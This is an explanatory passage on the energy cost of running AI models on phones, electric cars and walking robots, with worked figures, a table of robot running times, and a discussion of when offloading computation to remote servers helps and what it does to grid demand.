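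A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, so a phone running at 20 watts would drain it in 45 minutes and become too hot to hold. Spencer and Singh estimate that an AI agent uses about 50 watt-hours to reason through a task in four to six stages, more than three full phone batteries. That estimate comes from benchmark tests, and a well-run service probably needs less. A phone with a signal can avoid almost all of this energy use and heat by connecting to a remote computer, because it then only has to send the question and receive the answer.

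Cars can supply more power for computing. An electric car uses about 18 kilowatts at 100 kilometres per hour, so a 1-kilowatt computer, which uses as much power as 50 brains, would add only about 5%. In slow traffic, where the car might use 3 kilowatts, the computer would add a third. A remote link could help with choosing a route or interpreting an unusual scene, but not with emergency braking. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car travels less than 3 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second, which is shorter than a human driver's reaction time, but it travels 56 metres during a two-second loss of signal.

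Walking robots have the tightest budget. Suppose that a robot has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and its motors and sensors use 400 watts.

| Power of onboard computer | Running time |
|---|---|
| 20 W | 4.8 hours |
| 1 kW | 1.4 hours |
| 20 kW | 6 minutes |

A remote link can take over a robot's planning but not its balance. Once a robot with its weight a metre above the ground starts to tip, its lean nearly triples every third of a second, so its reflexes have to run on board. The link solves most of the power problem if those reflexes need only a small, efficient program, but much less of it if skilled movement turns out to need a large model running constantly.

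The link also moves the energy demand to the grid without removing it. A million robots that each needed 20 kilowatts of remote computing would draw 20 gigawatts, about as much as all the AI servers the IEA expects the world to add in 2030. They would need less if they shared chips and planned only occasionally.
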